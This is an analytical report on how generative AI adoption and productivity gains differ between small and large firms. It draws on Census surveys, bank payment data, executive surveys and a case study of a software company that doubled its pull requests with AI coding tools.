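Supporters of small firms can answer that scale is of little use to a company that is slow to make decisions. Some survey evidence supports them. The Belfer Center (2026) reports an October 2025 study by the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective in which 74% of firms said generative AI had brought a positive return, compared with only 57% of those with revenue of at least $2 billion. The largest firms may be slow, or they may have bought an expensive set-up that has yet to pay off. The percentages also don't measure the size of the returns.

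Chatterji and colleagues found that larger buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise used it less per employee. But among organisations of all sizes that had bought it by June 2025, the amount of text it generated roughly quadrupled by March 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how long the change took at one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The firm had several hundred engineers, so it would be well above the European limit for a medium-sized business. It measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

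The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The order itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept rising with use, and the firm reached its target only in the tenth month. A large firm can therefore change within a year, although this one was unusually keen and didn't limit what developers could spend on AI tools.

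AI may not have caused all of the doubling in output. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with developers whose AI use did not change as the comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase happened to all developers at once in early 2026, and may or may not be due to better AI models. Other methods gave smaller estimates, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

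The results behind the 46% figure also varied widely. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a firm with twenty years of accumulated code could be large enough to pay for AI and gain little from it.

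### More code and less review

He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the rise in pull requests did not come from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverted faulty or unwanted changes did not rise. The number of reverts per developer did rise, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

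| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

A manager who looked only at the target would have missed that people continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment, and that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size.

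The steady share of reverts is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the code is as good as before. A fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert, and people were reading less of the code. Some problems, such as code that is hard to change, can take years to appear. He and colleagues also did not measure what the extra code was worth. Customers may have received twice as many useful features, or many features they never use.

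The extra code was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code, one of the company's AI tools, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, the tool costs more than $10,000 per developer per year, compared with the $360 subscription in the fixed-cost model. This cost grows with the number of heavy users, so a large firm cannot spread it over more users as it does with set-up costs.

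## Which firms use AI and how much they use it

An American firm with three employees is about as likely to use AI as one with thirty, but a firm with three hundred is much more likely to use it than either. People without employees pay for AI less often than small employers do. Price does not seem to be the main thing keeping small firms from AI, since the gap with large firms remains even though subscriptions are available for $20 or $30 a month.

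### Use by size of firm

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. To smooth out short-term swings, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys for each size class, ending on 4 October 2026:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
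|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI more than somewhat larger ones, but only by one or two percentage points, and firms with 20 to 49 employees have caught up with the smallest. The pattern is probably real, because it appears repeatedly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the same J shape in earlier results from the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, also reports more use among the smallest firms than their size alone would predict.

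The cause is less clear. Allen notes that younger firms tend to be both small and active users of AI. Many very small firms may also be consultancies or design studios, where people work mostly at desks. Only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted last winter replied, so a small difference in which firms replied could produce a two-point bump.

The gap in AI use between the smallest and largest firms has grown this year. The U.S. Census Bureau found that from December 2025 to May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Use among the smallest firms then rose from below 20% in May to 23.3% in October. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

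AI use among both the largest and smallest firms is far ahead of a 2024 projection. Researchers at the U.S. Census Bureau calculated that, if trends continued, the largest firms would need another six years to reach a 25% usage rate and the smallest about 15. Two years later, the rate among the smallest firms is already nearly 25%, although part of the increase comes from a broader survey question that the Bureau introduced in November 2025.

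Allen notes that a yes-or-no question also makes AI use look more common in large firms, because they have more people who might be using it. If every worker had a 5% chance of using AI, at least one person would use it in 14% of firms with three workers and in almost 80% of firms with thirty. Yet the Census rates for firms of these two sizes are nearly equal. Either people in the three-person firm use AI much more, or whoever fills in the form for the larger firm leaves out minor use and use they don't know about. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives some support for the second explanation. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 23% had workers who used it for their tasks, sometimes without any formal decision by the firm.

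Firm size seems to matter more in Europe than in the United States. According to the Cyprus Mail, Eurostat found that 19.95% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* gives Eurostat's rates by size for 2024: 11% of small firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 41% of large ones. A large European firm was nearly four times as likely to use AI as a small one. In the recent American figures, firms with 250 or more employees are less than twice as likely to use it as those with 10 to 49.

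The exact ratios deserve little weight because the two surveys ask different questions and cover different years. But Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, also found that small and medium-sized firms were behind large ones in AI use in every country examined between 2021 and 2025.

### People who work alone

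The Census figures leave out businesses without employees, so the sample for the April 2026 release contained no solopreneurs. Johnson (2026), in *Census Data Shows Smallest Firms Leading Small-Business AI Adoption*, nevertheless presents the release as "pointed news for solopreneurs".

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments for AI by 4.6 million businesses with Chase accounts between 2019 and 2025, including people who work alone. It counted a business as an adopter from its first payment for any of more than 500 AI tools. The share of adopters rose from 5.2% at the start of 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. By then, 26.1% of businesses with employees had paid for AI, compared with 15.3% of those without.

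Nonemployers are catching up with employers in relative terms but falling further behind in percentage points. In January 2023, the rate of AI use was 9.6% among employers and 4% among nonemployers. The nonemployers' rate has since nearly quadrupled, while the employers' rate has not quite tripled, but the gap between them has almost doubled, from 5.6 percentage points to 10.8.

Revenue does not fully explain the gap between employers and nonemployers. Among businesses with revenue below $250,000, 27.6% of employers had paid for AI, compared with 14.3% of nonemployers. Among nonemployers with higher revenue, the share was still only 19%. Revenue made little difference among employers, and those above $250,000 were about two percentage points less likely to have paid than those below it. Across all businesses, however, those with higher revenue adopt AI at higher rates.

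At the same low revenue, businesses with employees are almost twice as likely to have bought AI as those without, though a basic subscription costs both the same. This fits poorly with the view that solo operators benefit first. The argument for small firms is that AI can fill in for staff the owner lacks, such as a bookkeeper or a marketer, so people with no staff should be the most eager buyers.

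JPMorganChase suggests that sole proprietors are short of time and skills rather than cash, because they run every part of the business themselves. It cites a 2025 survey by the National Federation of Independent Business, an American small-business association, in which 48% of respondents with no employees were at least somewhat familiar with AI, compared with 55% of those with one to nine employees and 82% of those with 50 or more.

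The number of people in each business can account for most of the gap. If a business has an owner and one employee, each as likely to buy an AI tool as a low-revenue nonemployer (14.3%), and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them buys is 26.6%. That is close to the 27.6% the bank observed. The calculation is rough, because employees don't usually hold the company card and two people in one office influence each other. Still, it shows that a large gap between businesses can exist even when the people in them are equally likely to buy.

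Solo workers may also pay from a personal account, which the bank's business data would miss. Many work in trades with less use for AI. At the end of 2025, 39.3% of businesses in the information industry and 30.3% in professional services had paid for AI, but only 8.9% in construction and 5.4% in transport and warehousing. The comparison at equal revenue doesn't adjust for industry, so a driver and a web designer who both take in $60,000 are in the same group.

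These objections weaken the evidence that working alone holds people back, but they don't show that solo workers are ahead. If the payment rates reflect real use, the average gain per paying nonemployer would have to be 1.7 times the gain per paying employer for the two groups to gain equally overall. The payment records don't rule this out, because they don't measure what the AI achieved.

Businesses founded in different years reached a 10% AI adoption rate at about the same time, after cheap generative AI had become widely available. Those founded in 2019 took 77 months, those founded in 2022 took 37, those founded in 2024 took 15, and those founded in 2025 took about six. For businesses that opened in the middle of 2019, 2022 and 2024, these periods ended in late 2025, summer 2025 and autumn 2025, respectively. Most of the difference in adoption time therefore comes from the years that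 older businesses operated before cheap generative AI was widely available.

The share of businesses that had already paid for AI when they opened was 1.2% for those founded in 2019, 4.1% for 2024 and 6.5% for 2025. Founders are now much more likely to start with a paid AI tool than in 2019, but more than nine in ten still start without one.

### How much firms spend and use

JPMorganChase counts a business as an AI adopter even if it paid for AI only once, three years ago. Fewer businesses pay regularly. Of those that paid for generative AI in 2025, 30% made at least 12 payments that year, up from 4% earlier in the study. This is a strict test, since a business that started its first monthly subscription in March could not meet it. Of the businesses that paid for AI in 2025, 72% paid for one service and 9% paid for three or more.

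Median spending on AI peaked at about $80 a month in 2022 and had fallen to roughly $30 by 2025. Firms that began paying in 2019 increased their spending from about $50 a month to about $90, but the median fell because so many newcomers started with a $20 subscription. After a year, firms that started in 2024 were spending only $29 a month. JPMorganChase thinks the early adopters were a different kind of firm, willing to pay more for tools with few proven uses.

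More recent card data show a similar pattern. Chase's *Profitability rises, payroll growth steadies, and AI usage expands* (2026) found that about 16% of the bank's small businesses paid for AI with a Chase business credit card in July 2026, up from less than 1% at the start of 2023. Most spent $50 or less that month. The share paying for AI was highest among businesses five to ten years old, at 17%, and was 13% among those at least 20 years old. Chase excludes customers with less than two years of account history, so the figures omit the newest firms.

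A small total bill for AI can still be a lot per worker. A translator working alone who spends $30 a month is spending $30 per worker, and a firm of ten would have to spend $300 a month to match that. Both would still be spending far less per worker than the software company that was spending $856 per developer per month on one AI coding tool. An owner with a $20 subscription and that company's engineers are both "using AI", but in very different ways.

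Chatterji and colleagues compared 417 listed American companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with 11,784 that had not. The median buyer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-buyer. Within an industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to buy. Buyers had also invested more in intangible assets, such as research and organisation. Companies with a lot of buildings and machinery per employee were generally less likely to buy.

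Among companies that had the product, larger ones had a smaller share of their staff active in a given week, and they sent fewer messages and generated less text per employee. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect the mix of jobs at larger companies. An insurer might buy accounts for its head office while its drivers and cleaners never log in, whereas everyone in a three-person firm is likely to use a computer for work.

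This pattern is not evidence that solo founders use AI most intensively, because nearly all the companies in the study are large by small-business standards. Chatterji and colleagues warn that the link between size and adoption could be quite different among small private firms. The data also cover only one product from one supplier, so a "non-buyer" may be using a rival's AI every day.

The companies that generated the most text with AI per employee had higher revenue and market value per employee than light users, even after adjusting for size and industry. In more detailed regressions, however, the link between revenue per employee and intensity of use was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Productive companies may also have more work that suits AI, in which case their AI use would not explain their success.

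In these companies, junior staff use AI the most. Early-career workers and trainees send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same company, while executives, founders and partners send fewer than average. A solo founder has no junior staff to delegate to and must do all the AI work alone.

AI still takes up a small part of the working week in most businesses. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

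### Why adoption figures disagree

Credible estimates of AI use among small businesses vary widely. Those based on payment records are usually low, and those based on surveys of owners and executives are high. Other estimates fall in between, including a European Commission poll reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The latest national Census rate comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) provides an index based on customers of Ramp, a business spending platform.

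| Source | Rate | Which businesses | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, card data, July 2026 | about 16% | Chase small businesses with card spending | paid for AI by business card that month |
| JPMorganChase, December 2025 | 17.7% | small businesses with Chase accounts | ever paid for AI |
| Kent Applied, from Census data, to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | American businesses with employees | used AI in the past two weeks |
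| The Brussels Times, October 2026 | 42% | small, medium and mid-sized EU companies | use AI or "algorithmic management" |
| Benaich, from Ramp data, September 2026 | 55.9% | Ramp's customers | paid for AI that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | firms in four countries | executives say the firm actively uses AI |
| Chase, owner survey, July 2026 | 83% | about 700 small-business owners | any use, including AI inside other software |

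The lowest and highest rates come from the same bank in the same month. Many of the 83% presumably use free tools, pay with personal cards or rely on AI features in software they already had. The two groups also differ, because the survey included owners who bank elsewhere. Free or bundled use is not necessarily trivial, since 44% of the owners surveyed said they used AI every day. Who gains depends a good deal on whether the two thirds missing from the lower rate use AI for substantial work or only occasionally for small tasks such as shortening an email.

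JPMorganChase notes that its rate of 17.7% is close to the Census Bureau's 17.8% for the same period, but the match is coincidental because the two rates measure different things. The Bureau surveys only employers, and the bank's rate for employers is 26.1%. The bank also counts any firm that has ever paid for AI, while the Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks and includes free tools.

Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used it only for advertisements could fairly answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and according to Allen, the rate in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate was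 around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% in Willison's first averages under the new question. Part of the increase between the two series comes from the change in wording, so reading them as one continuous series would overstate the growth in AI use.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The national rate barely moved, from 24.6% just before the change to 24.2% just after. However, IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now say they don't know whether they use it. The share was 10–11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

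Survey results also depend on who answers. A sole owner knows what the business uses, but in a large firm, the person who completes a government form may not know what the marketing team does, and staff may use AI without telling anyone. Although executives have a wider view, Allen suggests that they may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Customers of a modern spending platform such as Ramp are not typical either. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. That matches the Ramp figure for the month and is more than twice the Census rate.

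The rate of AI use also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. If a town has nine firms of two people and one firm of 82, and only the big firm uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use it, but 82% of its workers are at a firm that does. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but have only 26.6% of the employment, while those with 250 or more have 56.2%.

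Allen compares three estimates from late 2025. In the Census survey, about 18% of firms used AI, while about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. Allen thinks the estimates differ mainly because they sample different groups and count different things.

Census Bureau data suggest that counting workers instead of firms explains only part of the gap between the 18% and 78% estimates of AI use. Weighting by employment raises the bureau's rate for the same winter from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points. Most of the remainder probably comes from how each survey words its question, who answers and which firms agree to take part.

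The surveys differ much more on overall rates of AI use than on how firms of different sizes rank. The largest firms have the highest rates in both the Census and Atlanta Fed surveys. In the Atlanta Fed survey, rates of use of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were similar across all the other size classes.

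## What owners, executives and the business press report

About three quarters of small-business owners who use AI say it makes them more productive. Nearly nine in ten senior executives say it has had no effect on sales per employee at their firms. These results aren't directly comparable, because the two groups answered different questions. In a survey that put the same questions to small and large American firms, financial executives at large firms expected AI to raise revenue per worker by more than those at small firms did, almost entirely because the large firms expected to cut staff.

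### Small-business owners

Intuit sells AI tools and QuickBooks, an accounting program for small businesses. Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) draws on more than 34,000 survey responses, collected between July 2024 and January 2026, from businesses with up to 99 employees (50 in Australia) in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Intuit reports that 78% of American businesses using AI now say it has improved their productivity, up from 46% when the surveys began.

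Intuit's 78% figure may include owners who noticed no difference. Owners rated AI's effect on their productivity from 1 (very unhelpful) to 5 (very helpful), and Intuit counted the "top three" answers, which include "neutral".

The rise from 46% may also be smaller than it looks. The sample sizes suggest that Intuit put the question to everyone in the first three surveys and only to AI users in the last four, which would raise the percentage even if no owner had changed their mind. If so, AI users made up 70% of respondents in the later surveys, which fits the rates of use that Intuit reports. In July 2024, the share of businesses reporting higher productivity was also two or three points below the share using AI in each of the four countries, as one would expect if the total included non-users.

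Intuit also asked AI users about particular effects. American businesses answered as follows in January 2026:

| Effect of AI on | Increased | Decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 43% | 2% |
| Costs | 17% | 29% |
| Length of the workday | 8% | 27% |
| Number of employees | 17% | 4% |

Everyone else, more than half on the revenue question, saw no change or didn't know. An answer of "increased" also doesn't specify the amount, so an extra $50 a month counts the same as a doubling. Owners can see whether revenue rose but have to guess how much of the rise came from AI. Average real revenue at American businesses with one to nine employees fell by 3.46% in 2025, according to Intuit QuickBooks' own index. AI users may have done better than the rest, but their answers don't show by how much.

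Owners' spending is better evidence than their survey answers. Of the American businesses in Intuit's records that paid for AI in 2024, 86% also paid in 2025. This suggests most found it worth the money, although a single payment in January 2025 may have been enough to count. Only 12% of the businesses in these records had paid for a separate AI tool at any time since 2021, so most of the owners who report gains probably use free tools or AI features inside other software.

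*Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports on a survey of small firms by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business. Firms that use AI were at least seven percentage points more likely than others to report growth in sales, profit and staff. But the gap was slightly larger, at roughly ten points, between firms that use two or more technology platforms of any kind and "low-tech" firms. Growing firms probably buy more technology in general, including AI.

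The Chamber also reports that 78% of AI users think limiting their access would slow their growth, and that six in ten small businesses worry about the cost of differing state laws on privacy and AI. Both findings support the Chamber's lobbying for lighter regulation. They may still be accurate, but owners can judge whether they like a tool more reliably than they can estimate how fast they would have grown without it.

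The surveys differ most on jobs. In the Chamber's survey, 47% said AI was creating jobs and 6% said it was enabling cuts. In Intuit QuickBooks' survey, only 17% of American AI users said AI had increased employment at their own business. Some owners in the Chamber's survey may have been thinking of the wider economy.

PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers the payments industry, reported in *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026) that the share of owners who had skipped a full-time hire because of AI was 9.7 percentage points higher than the share who had laid someone off. This fits the argument that AI can supply a few hours of a specialist's work, so the owner never advertises the job. If sales then grow, revenue per worker rises, but employment records don't show that AI replaced anyone.

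### Managers and executives

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and early June for McKinsey, a consultancy that works mostly for large companies. Respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Although 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

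Small-business owners report a gap similar to the one between 80% and 37%. In Intuit's American figures, 78% rated AI as good for productivity, and 43% said it had raised revenue. Owners, too, seem to find it easier to save time with AI than to make money from it. The size of the organisations may therefore not explain the gap, although a large firm does have to find a use for the time each employee saves.

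The 43% and 37% figures do not show which group does better. Revenue can rise without profit rising, and an owner knows the firm's accounts better than a middle manager at a multinational does. McKinsey also classes organisations with revenue below $1 billion as "smaller", which could include a company with several thousand employees.

Tinkoff and colleagues show that the largest organisations are adopting AI agents faster. Among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were using agents beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The overall share reporting an effect on profit did not rise, although it should have if wider use brought profit quickly. The large organisations may be making investments that take years to pay off, as the J-curve predicts, or they may be spending money on agents that don't earn it back.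 About one in five respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI, with little difference by size.

### The same questions for small and large firms

Baslandze and colleagues asked 734 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, how AI had changed their firms in 2025 and how they expected it to change them in 2026. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) explains that 602 of the executives belong to the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. These panel members answered in November and early December 2025. The other 132 executives came from professional networks and answered by mid-January 2026. The response rate was 24% among the whole panel and 45% among members who had answered any survey in the past two years.

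A firm with fewer than 500 employees counts as small. The median firm in the sample had 118 employees, and three quarters had at least 29. The survey therefore covers many businesses that are small by American standards but provides very little evidence about people who work alone, because few of them have a chief financial officer.

These are the average answers, along with median spending:

| | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more employees |
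|---|---|---|
| Revenue change due to AI, 2025 | +0.54% | +1.04% |
| Staff change due to AI, 2025 | −0.01% | −0.01% |
| Expected revenue change, 2026 | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Expected staff change, 2026 | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied productivity growth, 2026 | 1.62% | 2.41% |
| Median AI spending per employee, 2026 | $357 | $258 |

No executive gave the implied figure directly. Baslandze and colleagues calculated it for each firm from two other answers:

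implied productivity growth = revenue change due to AI − staff change due to AI

The implied gain is 3% if an executive expects AI to raise revenue by 3% with no change in staff numbers, or to leave revenue unchanged with 3% fewer staff. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives 1.74% for small firms and 2.53% for large ones. Both are slightly above the published figures, probably because some executives answered only one of the two questions.

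Small and large firms expect almost exactly the same increase in revenue. Large firms lead by 0.79 percentage points in implied productivity because the two groups differ by 0.78 points on staffing.

If AI does the work of the people who leave, the lead is a real gain in output per worker. But part of the difference may exist because small firms cannot cut a fraction of a job. A 0.7% cut means seven jobs at an insurer with 1,000 staff, but only 7% of one job at the accountancy firm of ten, so the owner keeps everyone until AI can replace a whole job. The increase in staff that small firms expect is also tiny, at 0.08%, or one extra employee for every 1,250.

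Large firms also had the larger implied gain in 2025, about 1.05% compared with 0.55% at small firms, but nearly all of it came from revenue because staffing barely changed that year. These averages include firms that had not invested in AI, among them about half of the small firms. If that half gained nothing, the small firms that did invest gained about 1.1% on average. The average large firm gained roughly the same, though a few large firms had not invested either. Differences in adoption explain much less of the gap for 2026, because about 83% of small firms and 94% of large ones planned to spend something on AI.

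### What the typical firm expects

The 1.62% and 2.41% figures are almost certainly averages, although Baslandze and colleagues describe them as medians. Executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers replaced each band with its midpoint. A single firm's implied gain can therefore be a value such as 0%, 3% or 7.5%, but not 1.62%. The appendix also lists the median implied gain for all firms in 2026 as zero and the average as 1.8%, which matches the average of the two published figures weighted by the number of small and large firms.

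A median of zero means at least half the firms expected no gain in revenue per worker from AI in 2026. The average is positive because a minority expected gains of several percent.

The midpoints may also exaggerate those gains. An executive who expects a 1% rise in revenue has to choose the band from 1% to 5%, which the researchers count as 3%. They found that their main pattern across industries holds if they use the bottom of each band instead, but the gains would then be much smaller.

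Median total spending on AI for 2026 was $12,500 at small firms and $300,000 at large ones. Per employee, small firms expected to spend about 38% more than large ones and gain less. This roughly fits the fixed-cost argument, although an office where everyone has a subscription will also spend more per head than a company with warehouses. In a follow-up survey with 183 usable responses, large firms planned to put 31% of their AI money into building their own systems and 54% into subscriptions, services and training. Small firms planned to put in 24% and 65%, respectively.

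The executives' answers imply a high return on AI spending. At a small firm with revenue of $200,000 per worker, a gain of 1.62% would add $3,240 per worker a year, about nine times the median spending of $357. Only part of that revenue would be profit, and the spending figure probably excludes the hours staff lose while learning to use AI. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that some executives are too optimistic.

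Baslandze and colleagues also asked firms that invest in AI why they do so. Executives who gave high importance to reaching or serving customers made forecasts that implied productivity growth 1.1 points higher than others in the same broad sector. The difference was 1.2 points for those who gave high importance to developing products. Cutting labour costs had no reliable link with the expected gains, though it mattered somewhat more at large firms. When the researchers gave more weight to larger firms, the link with reaching customers weakened, so it probably comes mainly from smaller firms. This supports the idea that AI helps small firms most with work that nobody was doing, such as answering enquiries, but it is only a correlation between executives' motives and their forecasts.

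### Whether the forecasts will come true

Every 2026 figure in the survey is a forecast that chief financial officers made the previous winter. The appendix compares their forecasts of revenue, prices, costs and wages from 2022 to 2025 with what their firms later reported, and the industry averages match closely. AI's contribution to revenue is harder to forecast than revenue itself, and nobody can check those forecasts even afterwards, because a firm's accounts don't show what would have happened without AI.

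Executives have recently overestimated how often AI would lead to job cuts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the next year. A year later, only 14% said it had, according to Tinkoff and colleagues, who found the same pattern among people who answered both surveys. In this year's survey, 39% expect cuts.

Large firms' expected lead over smaller firms depends on job cuts. If large firms cut only half as many jobs as planned and everything else went as expected, their lead would fall from 0.79 points to about 0.44. If they cut none, it would almost disappear.

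### Why perceived gains are larger

Baslandze and colleagues also asked the executives directly how AI had changed output per worker. Their answers were well above the gains implied by revenue and staffing:

| Average change due to AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and staffing | 0.6% | 1.8% |

When asked directly, executives at small and large firms expected similar increases in output per worker for 2026, at 2.97% and 3.06%. The gap was wider for 2025, at 1.67% and 2.10%. Judging by revenue and headcount instead, a reader would expect large firms to gain more.

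Baslandze and colleagues think perceived gains are larger mainly because revenue takes time to catch up. A team may already finish reports faster but spend the saved time on learning and experiments, or on better work that customers don't yet pay more for. They point out that the 1.8% gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied for 2026, and that the two are close in every broad sector.

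That match fits a delay of about a year but doesn't confirm one, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives and shows only that they expect the revenue to come. The gap could also be permanent, since employees may keep the saved time as leisure, or competition may force firms to pass the gain on to customers. Executives who have just approved an AI budget also have a reason to think it is working.

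Executives also tell investors mostly about productivity gains they expect from AI, not gains they have already made. Fortune reports that in the St. Louis Fed's analysis of corporate earnings calls, about 95% of sentences linking AI with productivity described expected gains, a share that has not fallen since 2023. The analysis covers only listed companies, so it doesn't show whether owners of small firms talk differently.

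### Nine in ten saw no effect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries how AI had affected sales per employee at their own firms over the past three years. Of these executives, 89% reported no effect, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees.

The headline of Ma (2026), *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, gives a similar figure. But the 89% of firms that saw no effect include firms that don't use AI, and only 69% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use it. If all the firms that saw an effect were AI users, about 16% of users saw one. The three-year period also began when ChatGPT was at most a few months old, so many of the users probably adopted AI well into it.

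The survey of financial executives is closer to this result than its positive averages suggest. In 2025, at least three quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero or less, and between a tenth and a quarter had a positive one. That is close to the 11% of firms where Yotzov and colleagues' executives saw some effect. The headline result of one survey is an average gain and that of the other is the share of firms that saw none, but in both the typical firm has had no gain yet in revenue per worker.

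Executives' forecasts are harder to reconcile. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, while those in the United States expected 2.25%. Baslandze and colleagues' survey, also of American firms, implied a gain of 1.8% for 2026 alone. The surveys overlapped in time, and researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta worked on both. The large difference in pace suggests that the wording and the choice of firms strongly affect the answers, so a gap of 0.79 points between small and large firms deserves little weight until it appears in actual results.

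In both surveys, executives at larger firms expected bigger productivity gains and deeper job cuts. Across the four countries, executives expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7% over three years, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. A one-person business has no staff to cut, so it can get only the gain from higher output.

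### Revenue per worker at listed companies

The most widely repeated evidence that AI favours large companies comes from the stock market. In autumn 2025, Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, compared revenue per worker in the S&P 500, which covers about 500 of the largest listed American companies, and the Russell 2000, which covers about 2,000 smaller ones. *Small Businesses Aren’t Seeing the Same AI Gains as Big Corporations* (Crumley, 2025) reports his finding that productivity had risen 5.5% in the S&P 500 and fallen 12.3% in the Russell 2000 since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kwon's team thought that large companies were better able to use AI at scale.

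Wells Fargo has since updated the comparison. According to Dranishnikova, an Oninvest reporter, the increase for the S&P 500 has reached 8.1% after inflation, while the Russell 2000 companies have begun to show "some efficiency gains to start the year". Duprey (2026), in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, reports a similar comparison by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok found that since the start of 2023, revenue per employee has risen 20% at the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and fallen 14% in the Russell 2000.

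Neither comparison includes data on which companies use AI. Kwon and Slok measured all changes in revenue and staffing after a certain date and left readers to connect them with AI. Among the many other developments in those years, Duprey mentions high interest rates, which make borrowing more expensive for small companies, and the job cuts that followed large technology companies' hiring spree of 2020 to 2022. In Fortune (2025), Bank of America's research arm attributes rising productivity at the largest companies partly to what they learned from post-pandemic inflation.

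Kwon's 17.8-point gap also comes mostly from a 12.3% fall in revenue per worker at small companies, rather than from the 5.5% rise at large ones. Slow adoption of AI could explain flat productivity, but it hardly explains a fall of that size. Small companies might have lost some customers to large rivals that use AI, but Kwon's figures cannot separate that effect from those of a weak market or expensive debt.

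Crumley objects that the measure rewards layoffs. Amazon, for example, had just announced 14,000 job cuts. Crumley suggests that small-company bosses are more reluctant to dismiss people they work with every day. If so, part of the gap reflects that reluctance, and AI may have been equally useful to both groups.

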